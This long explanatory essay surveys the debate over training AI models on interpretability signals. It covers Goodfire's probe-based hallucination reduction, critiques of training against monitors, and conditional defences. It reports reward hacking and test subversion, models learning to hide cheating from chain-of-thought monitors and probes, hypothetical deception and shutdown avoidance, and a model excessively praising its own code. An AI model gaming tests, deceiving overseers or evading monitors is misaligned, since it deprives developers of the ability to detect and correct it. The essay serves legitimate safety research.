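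Goodfire suggests using separate tools for training and testing to address the objection that training on an internal reading makes it useless for monitoring. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer could use slow, thorough tools for a test before release. McGrath admits that tools which share assumptions may also share weaknesses, and that all the proposed solutions are hypothetical until researchers test them.

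### Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards

Goodfire's first demonstration of intentional design was the experiment on Gemma-3-12B-IT, also published in February 2026. Prasad and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), aims to reduce hallucinations, which in this experiment are specific claims that a web search contradicts or fails to support.

The researchers began with about 21,000 prompts that asked for detailed factual answers, on subjects ranging from biography to law. Gemma answered each prompt four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model that could search the web, extracted the individual claims and checked each one twice. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. Of almost five million claims, Gemini labelled 65% as supported, 23% as unsupported and 12% as undecided. An average answer contained 65 claims,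 of which about 15 were unsupported.

The prompt then attributed each unsupported claim to a "student" and let Gemma maintain it, correct it, or retract it without offering a replacement. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

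| Probe | What it predicts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Finds the individual claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | Decides which claims need attention |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error, or failed in one of four ways | Supplies the reward for corrections |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right claim | Supplies the reward for retractions |

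During reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer. The localisation and classification probes use the copy's activations to flag claims. Training then compares 32 attempted corrections or retractions of the same claim.

The reward multiplies the probe's probability of success by legibility and relevance, both of which the original Gemma judges yes or no from the text. Even with a high probe score, a correction gets no reward unless it names the error and offers a specific replacement. In the full recipe, an illegible correction receives −0.2.

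Retractions are easier than corrections, so a policy could earn high rewards by retracting everything. To prevent this, the researchers subtract an adjustable penalty from the retraction probe's score and multiply the result by 0.65. If the penalty is 0.1 and the probes score a correction and a retraction at 0.9 each, the correction earns 0.9 and the retraction earns (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52. The penalty rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. If they make up half, it rises by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.02. The probes estimate whether a response succeeded, but even in this experiment the researchers set by hand how much a correction is worth compared with a retraction.

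The method follows McGrath's principle because no gradient passes through the probes.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

As the trained model writes, the probes read its own activations. When they flag a claim, the model adds a correction or retraction, then continues the answer. In the most elaborate version, the model writes 32 candidates and the probes help choose one. On 999 test prompts, this version left 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma without monitoring.

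Counts from three training runs break this figure down. The original model averaged 17.5 hallucinations per answer. The trained model averaged 15.8 without the probes, a reduction of 10%. Inserting corrections as the model wrote led it to make fewer errors in the text that followed, which lowered the average to 9.6, a further 35 percentage points. The corrections and retractions themselves dealt with about 3.1 of the remaining errors per answer, but they also changed or withdrew about 0.9 correct claims. The net gain of 2.2 accounts for the last 13 points and leaves about 7.4 hallucinations per answer.

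The same calculation separates the effect of training from the effect of monitoring:

| Set-up | Fewer errors in unaided answers | Fewer errors after inserted corrections | Errors corrected or retracted, net | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, monitored, corrections inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections made separately | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
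| Trained model, corrections inserted, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

More than half of the headline figure requires no training. The original model reaches 31% when the probes monitor it and it inserts its own corrections. Training adds about 26 points, but only 10 of these remain without the monitoring. Those 10 points are a side effect, since training rewarded the model only for corrections and retractions, not for avoiding errors.

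Prasad and colleagues don't know exactly why inserted corrections help so much. Correcting an early mistake can prevent later claims that build on it. The model may also become more cautious in general when its answer contains corrections.

The hallucination count also treats a false claim as removed once the model corrects or retracts it, even though the claim stays in the answer. In the best-of-32 version, the model corrected about 22% of the real errors that the probes caught, retracted about 36%, and left 42% unresolved. In most of the successful cases, then, the reader learns that a claim is unreliable but doesn't get the right answer.

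Training also made the model worse at handling false alarms. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 29 to 44% of the time. The trained model almost never did, probably because maintaining a claim earned no reward. This had a limited effect on the totals because there was only about one false alarm per answer, but it would matter more with a less accurate detector.

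### Cost and comparison with a model judge

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to supply the rewards would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 updates. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less. Each update used 32,768 corrections, so the cost per correction was 3.5 cents for Gemini and about 0.04 cents for the probes.

The smaller figure covers only the rewards during training. The researchers had already paid for Gemini to check almost five million claims and grade about 660,000 corrections and retractions. That expense is easier to justify if developers can reuse the probes in later runs or for monitoring.

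One alternative, which would take fewer resources, is to ask Gemma to judge its own corrections. The researchers had the original Gemma write up to 256 responses to each flagged error. The probes scored the responses in one condition, and Gemma rated them from 1 to 10 in the other. With a single response, Gemma corrected or retracted about 17% of the errors. With 256 responses, using the probes' scores raised this to about 34%. Using Gemma's own ratings improved the rate only slightly, leaving it nearly 15 percentage points below the rate with the probes.

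This is the experiment's best evidence that a model can represent information that doesn't appear in its output, because the probes and the ratings came from the same model. But the probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded examples, while Gemma was only given a prompt, so the training may explain some of the difference. Training Gemma to give ratings using the same labels would make the comparison fairer.

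### Side effects and limits

The researchers checked whether the model had reduced its errors by becoming less informative. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. With inserted corrections, the average fell to about 59 claims per answer.

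They also ran ten standard benchmarks. Nine scores changed by no more than one point, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Prasad and colleagues list several limits. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and evaluated the results, using the same prompts and tools, so an error in its judgement could affect both. They audited many cases by hand to reduce this risk. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made the model's writing break down. They found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but they accept that it might with further training. Goodfire's later experiments examine this question in other settings.

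The evidence also comes from one model and one kind of behaviour, hallucination. This may be an unusually favourable case, since a model that is unsure of a fact can say so. With other goals, there may be no such easy honest alternative.

### Silico and Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire sells the approach that these results support. Its funding announcement *our series b* lists intentional design as one of two main uses of the platform it deploys with customers. Its promotional page *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises the 90-fold saving and "no degradation in standard benchmarks", but doesn't mention the two-point fall on MMLU.

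Goodfire has since turned its internal research tools into a product called Silico. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes it as an agent that plans experiments, runs them across several computers and returns the results for inspection. Customers can use it to replicate research on their own models and data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price for businesses as $1,000 per user per month, while projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can cost millions of dollars.

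When Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, it published an account of the agent reproducing RLFR. A successful reproduction makes it more likely that other teams could follow the procedure, but it is weaker evidence than an independent replication because Goodfire developed the method, built the agent and reported the result.

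## The case for keeping internal evidence out of training

Opponents of internal rewards mostly accept that a probe can reveal something true about a model. They want developers to use that information to check models, and they argue that training on it ruins the check.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 27 concerns training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts that serve goals the developers would reject. Yudkowsky expects such training to favour partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect, which is why he says it "optimizes against interpretability".

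In item 31, Yudkowsky argues that a system which understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, so its behaviour cannot settle whether it is safe. He adds in item 17 that developers have no general way to put particular inner properties into a system or to verify that they are there. If both claims are right, evidence from inside the model is scarce and hard to replace. Yudkowsky still doesn't expect this evidence to be enough, because knowing that a moderately capable system is planning something terrible would not tell anyone how to build a more capable one that isn't.

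Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output by some method, and developers analyse the method with some technique. Under his rule, they should train only on the output, never on the method or the technique, because the technique is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, considers both arguments correct for ordinary language models but defends research on a different, brain-like design.

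### How training can ruin a check

A check is informative when its result depends on what developers want to know. If developers did not use a probe for lying in training, training did not push the model towards lies that the probe misses. Once training rewards low readings, a low reading may mean either that the model has stopped lying or that the probe no longer detects its lies.

The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tool catches, further training for capability produces new ones, and the cycle repeats. Suppose each round produces 20 bad behaviours and the tool catches 90% of them. Two survive each round, so after ten rounds the model has 20 bad behaviours that the tool doesn't detect.

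This can happen even when no gradient passes through the probe. Byrnes imagines a model with two ways of deceiving people, only one of which triggers a probe. If the model happens to deceive in the way the probe misses, it earns more reward, and training makes that kind of deception more frequent. Detaching the score, as Prasad and colleagues did, therefore blocks the most direct route to evasion but not this one.

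Byrnes applies the argument to any system that turns activations into a score, however sophisticated, even a team of researchers who study each activation for a week. He makes an exception for a tool thorough enough to detect every bad thought, but he thinks such a tool is unlikely.

The damage from breaking a probe depends on the concept it detects. If training broke a probe for excessive emojis, developers could still count the emojis. They might have no other way to detect deception, which may also be the hardest thing to train away. *Deep Deceptiveness*, another forum post, argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving people would advance a system's goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts may find a way to exploit this one, perhaps by combining steps that each look innocent. Training against every known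 sign of deception would remove those signs, but deception would still advance the system's goals. The post supports this with an invented story about a future system, so it describes a possible failure but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

The damage might also spread to tools that weren't used in training. Linear probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders all look for concepts as directions. If training moved a concept into a form that no direction captures, they could all miss it. This possibility is the weak point in Goodfire's proposal to train with some tools and test with others. But evasion could also be specific to one probe, in which case a new probe would still find the concept.

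### The comparison with a held-out test

Critics often compare interpretability to a held-out test set. Machine-learning researchers set aside some examples during training and use them afterwards to test what the model has learned. If those examples get into the training data, the model can score well by memorising the answers.

A hypothetical example shows what a developer could lose by training on internal evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. An interpretability tool flags 90% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of models without one, and the developer releases only models that pass. The chance that a model has a hidden goal and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the chance that it has none and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A model that passes therefore has a 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%, chance of having a hidden goal, down from 20% before the test.

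Now suppose the developer trains against the tool, which then flags only 10% of models with a hidden goal.

| Use of the tool | Chance of a hidden goal before the check | Hidden goals flagged | Chance of a hidden goal after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the check | 20% | 90% | 2.6% |
| In training, which doesn't reduce hidden goals | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| In training, which halves hidden goals | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
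| In training, which halves hidden goals and leaves the tool intact | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |

In the third row, training makes models safer on average, but a model that passes is almost four times as likely to have a hidden goal as in the first row. With the damaged tool, training would have to reduce the original 20% to about 2.7% to match the first row. The last row shows what supporters hope for. The disagreement is largely about how much accuracy the tool keeps after training, which experiments on probes have begun to measure.

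Internal evidence is harder to replace than a test set, because researchers can usually write new test questions but have few independent ways to examine a model's internals. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check activations, but after training on activations there is no deeper level to check.

A held-out check also loses value gradually as people act on it. Zvi argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some optimisation pressure. If developers fix every flaw the monitor helps them find in a training task, the remaining flaws are those it missed, and the model may learn to exploit them. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility in 2025 but had found no evidence that it happened.

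Taken literally, this would make a check useless, since developers could never respond to a warning. Mowshowitz instead holds that developers can apply only a limited amount of this pressure and should use it carefully. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a different safeguard. Developers would evaluate the model as it was before it was trained on interpretability tools, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. Evaluating the old version would still not detect problems that the later training introduced.

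### The objection to supplying frontier developers

Some critics accept research on small models, which can show how easily evasion occurs, but object to helping the companies that build the most capable models adopt the method. They fear that Goodfire intends to provide this help for money.

Critics are partly concerned about incentives. Mowshowitz observes that training against a monitor makes a model look better in the short run, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. Critics also expect companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes evasion. They think companies should instead have to show that it doesn't, because a company without an independent detector might see only that its problem had disappeared.

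Goodfire now works with one of these companies, in a role closer to checking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models and safeguards. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, and that their main aims include monitoring and debugging training runs. Monitoring a run keeps the tools out of the reward, but debugging is less clear-cut because the developer changes the training in response to what the tools find.

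### The 2025 experiment on written reasoning

The best-known evidence of evasion comes from chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini had to make programs pass their unit tests. The model sometimes cheated by subverting the tests. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught far more of this cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

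The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The penalised model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. These results match both parts of Yudkowsky's prediction.

In the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the research paper, a small amount of optimisation produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the comparison model, but evasion appeared with more training. Mowshowitz's explanation is that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to discover than not cheating. A short experiment could therefore make the penalty look safe.

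In the penalty experiment, the monitor had access only to the model's reasoning. OpenAI notes that a monitor with access to the actions as well would have caught some of the cheating that this one missed. OpenAI still advised developers against applying strong training pressure to written reasoning, and urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intent.

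Evading a probe could be harder or easier than evading a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. A model can leave an intention out of its reasoning and still act on it, but its activations must represent the intention in some form because they produce the action. Training would have to change that representation so that the probe missed it, which may be harder to learn. On the other hand, a linear probe is a much simpler monitor than GPT-4o, and a gradient through the probe's score can alter the activations directly. People can also read the reasoning themselves and notice that it doesn't fit the model's actions, whereas they need a working tool to interpret activations. The 2025 result shows that a model can learn to evade a monitor under reinforcement learning, but because of these differences it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to evade a probe.

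A model's written reasoning may become uninformative even if developers keep it out of the reward. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception there. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as OpenAI builds more intelligent systems. They found that better base models and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. If their forecast is right, developers will depend more on activations for monitoring and will lose more if training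 makes activations unreliable.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's guidelines call for keeping a model's reasoning separate from its reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning but should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

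OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders, language models that help set the reward, were given the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood, an outside research organisation, mostly agreed with its analysis. The episode suggests that limited exposure need not cause the evasion seen in 2025, but also that a developer can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to.

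OpenAI also uses internal evidence for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes activation classifiers, a kind of probe, as part of its expanded monitoring. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the classifiers pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator. The monitoring covers all training with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. OpenAI is using the classifiers here to raise alarms about training runs, which is the use that critics of internal rewards want to protect.

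OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before release. OpenAI has also added monitorability results to the system cards (safety reports on individual models) for o3 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It has released data and code so that other developers can run many of the same tests. These tests concern written reasoning, so a good result doesn't show that a probe can still read the model's activations. Anthropic's system cards have recently begun to include interpretability evidence, but this use is still experimental.

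## The case for using internal signals under conditions

Several people support using internal rewards only under certain conditions. They mostly accept that training against a probe can break it, but they disagree about what determines whether this happens, and so about what developers should check first.

### Research before a decision about use

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes the mildest of these positions in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), which he wrote partly in response to criticism of Goodfire. He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most capable models would do more good than harm. He thinks the answer depends on facts that researchers haven't established, and that refusing to investigate them would be a mistake.

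Nanda wants an answer because some goals are hard to express as rules about outputs. For example, developers may want to know whether a model did something for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it noticed it was being tested. He also sees no fundamental reason why training pressure should be acceptable on outputs but forbidden on internals. By convention, developers apply it to outputs but avoid applying it to written reasoning.

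His open questions include whether training against a probe also breaks other tools, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also asks whether internals let developers do anything that existing methods can't. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports a small experiment that gives a discouraging answer to this second question for one case. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit a planted bug in a program that checked its arithmetic. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the output. However, the model learned only crude cheats, which are the easiest to catch from the output.

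Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that training on internals differs from training on outputs because it leaves developers no deeper level to check. Nanda answered that internals have more than one level, so nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work if linear probes fail. He also doubts that developers would lose much at present, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and thinks internals have so far proved important only in probes that detect misuse.

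Nanda's position also relies on the claim that frontier developers won't adopt these methods soon because their training software is so hard to change. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected developers to avoid the extra complexity unless the gains were large. OpenAI has since used activation classifiers to monitor its training runs, so some of the necessary infrastructure now exists.

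The case for researching the method would be much weaker if developers adopted it before anyone had answered Nanda's questions. If training against one internal tool reliably broke the others that developers needed, the case for using the method would fail.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes's condition concerns the system's design. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that the human brain already trains on readings of its own internals. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and they can't see it. The brain's reward must therefore respond to a belief, which is a pattern inside a learned model of the world.

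Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and uses prediction errors to update beliefs and rewards to update desires. In his simplified model, desires are weights that convert beliefs about a plan into a score for that plan.

Suppose someone considers ignoring a friend's call for help. They believe with strength 0.8 that the friend would suffer, and with strength 0.5 that they would have a quiet evening. If their desires give suffering a weight of −2 and quiet a weight of +1, the plan scores −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.1. Feeling bad about the friend can change the −2 to −3, which lowers the score to −1.9. It doesn't directly change the 0.8, which depends on evidence about the friend. A language model doesn't separate beliefs from desires in this way, so training could reduce a penalty for suffering by lowering the model's belief that the friend would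 suffer instead of changing what the model does.

The design therefore works only if updates from the reward don't reach the part of the system that supplies the reading. Even then, as Byrnes acknowledges, the reward can reinforce a deceptive plan that the probe misses, although it can't directly create one.

One commenter suggested that the human version survives because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful in many ways. Byrnes replied that a belief can stay accurate and still fail to trigger the reward. He suggests that many autistic adults find innate social reactions overwhelming and unconsciously learn to avoid triggering them, while still understanding that someone is angry. So he doesn't consider the human version very robust either.

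A more serious objection is that the brain may not work this way. Another commenter could imagine the brain rewarding itself by reading a model of physical space, but doubted that it could do so for something as complicated as another person's mental state. If this doubt is correct, Byrnes's argument no longer has a working example.

Applying the idea to language models would also require a way to separate desires from beliefs. A commenter proposed gradient routing, which restricts particular updates to chosen weights, so that the internal reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable. Researchers could test any proposed separation by comparing the probe's accuracy on the same texts before and after training. If accuracy fell, the reward had probably changed the beliefs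 too.

### The depth of the measured feature

Another view is that the danger depends on how superficial the measured feature is compared with the behaviour. On this view, the danger is greater when the model can easily disguise the feature without impairing its reasoning, and when training strongly favours the behaviour.

A model may avoid being shut down because it can achieve almost any goal better while it is running, which gives it a strong reason to keep doing so. A linear probe detects only one of the ways the model could represent this plan. If training penalized what the probe detected, disguising the plan would probably be easier for the model than abandoning it. A probe might stay accurate for longer if it measured something the model needed in order to think, and if developers used it early in training against a bad habit that the model didn't need.

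Nanda makes a similar comparison when he predicts that internal signals will work best for shaping how a model generalises. If a model can fit its training data by learning either a good habit or a bad one, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the good habit is to learn. But it has to be very robust if the model can succeed only by breaking it. He cites concept ablation fine-tuning, which he helped to develop, as a partial success in the first, easier case.

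Continually updating a probe can make it harder to evade. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed recalculating the probe from labelled examples throughout training and letting the gradient pass through that calculation. Moving the concept to a new direction would then not help the model evade the probe, because the probe would follow it. The model could still evade the probe by encoding the concept in a form that no linear probe can read, though the commenter doubted that training would often produce such a form.

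Nanda is more worried by updated probes than by fixed ones. He expects that a new probe could still read the concept in a model trained against a fixed probe, but that repeated updates would push the model towards making the concept unreadable by any probe. A commenter on Nanda's post, who had proposed updating the probe, objected that the model might keep moving the concept from one direction to another, leaving it readable each time. Nanda replied that continued training would eventually break developers' ability to probe the model. He also admits that updating probably makes the training more effective, so his concern is partly that developers will have good reasons to do it.

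The main weakness of the argument from depth is that nobody can reliably measure depth in advance. Training also acts on parts of the computation that researchers haven't interpreted, so a feature may look essential only because they haven't found other ways the model could produce the behaviour. If a short trial reduced the feature's reading without changing the behaviour or the model's general performance, the feature was too superficial.

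### How fast misalignment and interpretability decline

In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), forum user williawa accepts Yudkowsky's warning that training favours both better thoughts and better-hidden ones, but points out that the proportion of each may vary enormously. A method could be worth using if it removed a lot of misalignment with little loss of interpretability.

Suppose an accurate probe flags reward hacking in 16 of 32 rollouts. Of the other 16, perhaps one is a hack that it missed and 15 are honest. If training reinforces those 16 equally, it mostly encourages honesty. If training instead uses a gradient through the probe's score, it can shift the single direction that the probe reads more easily than it can change the behaviour, because the model may represent reward hacking in many places.

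williawa therefore ranks the gradient through the score as the worst method and a probe score in the reward as better. A frozen reader, which Goodfire used, ranks higher still, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires comes top, although williawa expects it to be hard to achieve in language models. The argument probably fails for a superintelligent system that actively works out how to defeat the probe. But williawa thinks this would be difficult even for a capable system, much as a person would struggle to fool a brain scanner that detected 99.9% of their lies.

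*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) challenges the assumption that rare misses stay rare. Reinforcement learning is useful because it can find and amplify behaviour that a model almost never shows at first. Suppose a model produces one undetected lie for every 10,000 honest answers, and each update increases the odds of the lie by 10%. Undetected lies and honest answers become equally common after about 97 updates, or after about 926 if the increase is 1% per update.

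*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports coding experiments in which models became honest when the penalties on the probe's score and on KL divergence were both strong enough. The critic is also sceptical of this encouraging result, and thinks the training was too short to show what would happen eventually.

A commenter replied that training on a detached score at least doesn't directly encourage the model to disguise its activations. One could rotate the directions a model uses internally and adjust its weights so that it still wrote exactly the same text. An update that only makes some texts more likely than others doesn't push the model towards such a rotation. This answers the worry about disguised activations, but not the one about rare lies. Such lies become more common only if they earn more reward than honest answers, so williawa's argument is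 strongest for tasks the model can already do honestly. The argument would fail if, in longer runs, undetected hacks made up a growing share of the rollouts that the probe passed.

### Keeping some methods for checking

Another view is that the mistake is to train on every reliable method and keep none for checking. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on written reasoning. In a comment quoted in *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), he insists that developers keep at least one test of what a model is really thinking, and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He considers written reasoning the best candidate. Developers who followed this rule could train on some probes and still use written reasoning as a check, provided the two were different enough.

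*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) develops this into a proposal to assemble a varied set of detectors, train on some and reserve the rest for testing. It also describes Matt MacDermott's argument that developers should reject models that fail a reserved test rather than penalise them. Suppose 90% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers penalise failure and models easily learn to evade the test, only 10% of models are still aligned. If developers instead discard every model that fails and try again with a different training method, half of the models that pass are aligned, because 9% of attempts produce an aligned model that passes and 9% produce a misaligned model that passes.

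The proposal's author suggests that if the detectors are varied enough, training on all of them might even be acceptable, since behaving well could be easier than fooling every one. A commenter objected that only a test kept out of training can show whether the model is behaving well or fooling the detectors. The author replied that parents don't avoid teaching their children good behaviour just to keep a test of their character, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect. The analogy doesn't answer the objection, because parents have other ways of finding out what their children are like.

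A test may deteriorate even if it is kept out of training. In *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a coding task that was easy to cheat at, penalising it with either a probe or a language-model monitor. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse at telling cheats from honest solutions, and training against weak monitors made the probes worse at it. Training against a strong monitor improved most of the others. In one run against a weak monitor, the model began to praise all its code excessively, and a strong monitor not used in training began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.81. The study covers one model and one task, with wide margins of error.

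Proponents also disagree about timing. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* recommends training on interpretability only once, at the very end, so that later training for capability can't build on whatever bad behaviour survived. williawa would do it nearer the beginning, when the model is less able to resist and good motives might become established. Neither offers an experiment comparing the two.

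### What each position would accept as evidence

Few of these people name a decisive test, but their arguments imply what they should look for:

| Position | Evidence for using internal signals | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda: do the research before deciding | Other tools still work after training, and internals achieve something that existing methods can't | Training against one tool breaks the others that developers need |
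| Byrnes: separate beliefs from desires | The probe stays accurate on the same texts after training | The probe becomes less accurate on those texts |
| Measure something deep | The model can't disguise the feature without becoming less capable | The reading falls while behaviour and capability stay the same |
| williawa: compare the rates | Misbehaviour falls much faster than the probe's accuracy, even in long runs | Undetected misbehaviour takes up a growing share of the rollouts that pass |
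| Kokotajlo: keep a test in reserve | A sufficiently different, unused test still separates good behaviour from bad | The unused test deteriorates along with the tools used in training |

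## Pointing training at values the model already represents

The internal rewards described so far each target a single concept, such as harm or hallucination. A more ambitious proposal is to target human values as a whole. A model that can predict much of human writing has probably learned a great deal about what people value. If so, developers only need to point training at the model's existing representation of human values, rather than define those values themselves.

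*Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), a forum post, presents this as an answer to Yudkowsky's older argument that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe to give a powerful system, because the system could satisfy a smaller wish in ways nobody wanted. The post agrees that a system has to understand a whole morality, but argues that language models already do. A short text can then be enough to specify that morality, much as a short shelf mark can identify a long book. For this to work, the model must have learned the right morality, and the text must pick out that morality rather than a similar one.

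### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed editing a model directly to point it at values it already represents. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it relies on two assumptions.

One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds learning about the same world end up with much the same concepts. Wentworth's later post *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) illustrates this with a gas in a box. Because the molecules collide chaotically, almost everything an observer knows about them soon becomes useless for prediction, except their total energy, their number and the size of the box. Humans, aliens and superintelligent machines would all do best to describe the gas by those three quantities. If the same is true of what people want, a model should have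 a concept close to the human one. The target of training could be human values, the user's intention or corrigibility (accepting correction from people).

The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the model, meaning a process that can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Wentworth thinks people have such a process, and gives the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

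Given both assumptions, developers would take three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search, by rewiring the model or setting the search's input.

Wentworth's plan is like changing the destination in a car's navigation system, which leaves the method of finding a route the same. The plan needs no reward, but Wentworth would still repeat the steps during training so that a half-formed search doesn't become directed at a bad goal first.

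Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making a system pursue it. Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave the outer one. He wouldn't rely on it for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to build the target from the model's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

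Retargeting was still his plan at the end of 2025. By then he and his collaborator had results on what information a natural concept has to carry, but much less on how a neural network represents it, which developers would need to know for the first step.

### Objections to retargeting

A model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of human values may be vague. For example, its concept of fairness might fit everyday cases but not settle whether people should get equal shares or shares according to need. A search aimed at this concept would behave well while both rules led to the same division, but when they differed, the concept wouldn't determine which to follow. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* adds that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and so may be less natural for an AI. How people's values would change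 as they learned more may also depend on how human minds are built.

*Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that specifying a target takes less effort the closer a model's concepts are to human ones. As a rough illustration, picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers. If no single concept fits and developers have to combine 50, they need about 1,000 answers, plus a rule for combining the concepts. If the match is poor enough, specifying the target this way takes as much information as defining it directly.

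The model may also lack the kind of search Wentworth needs. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the researcher Rohin Shah argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the specialised shortcuts a system learns for its usual tasks. A model might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would go into producing them, so changing how the model chose among them might achieve little.

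Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for a new goal. For example, to find a way through a maze, it can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a guide, which works for any start and finish. Shah accepted that a model could be built this way but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

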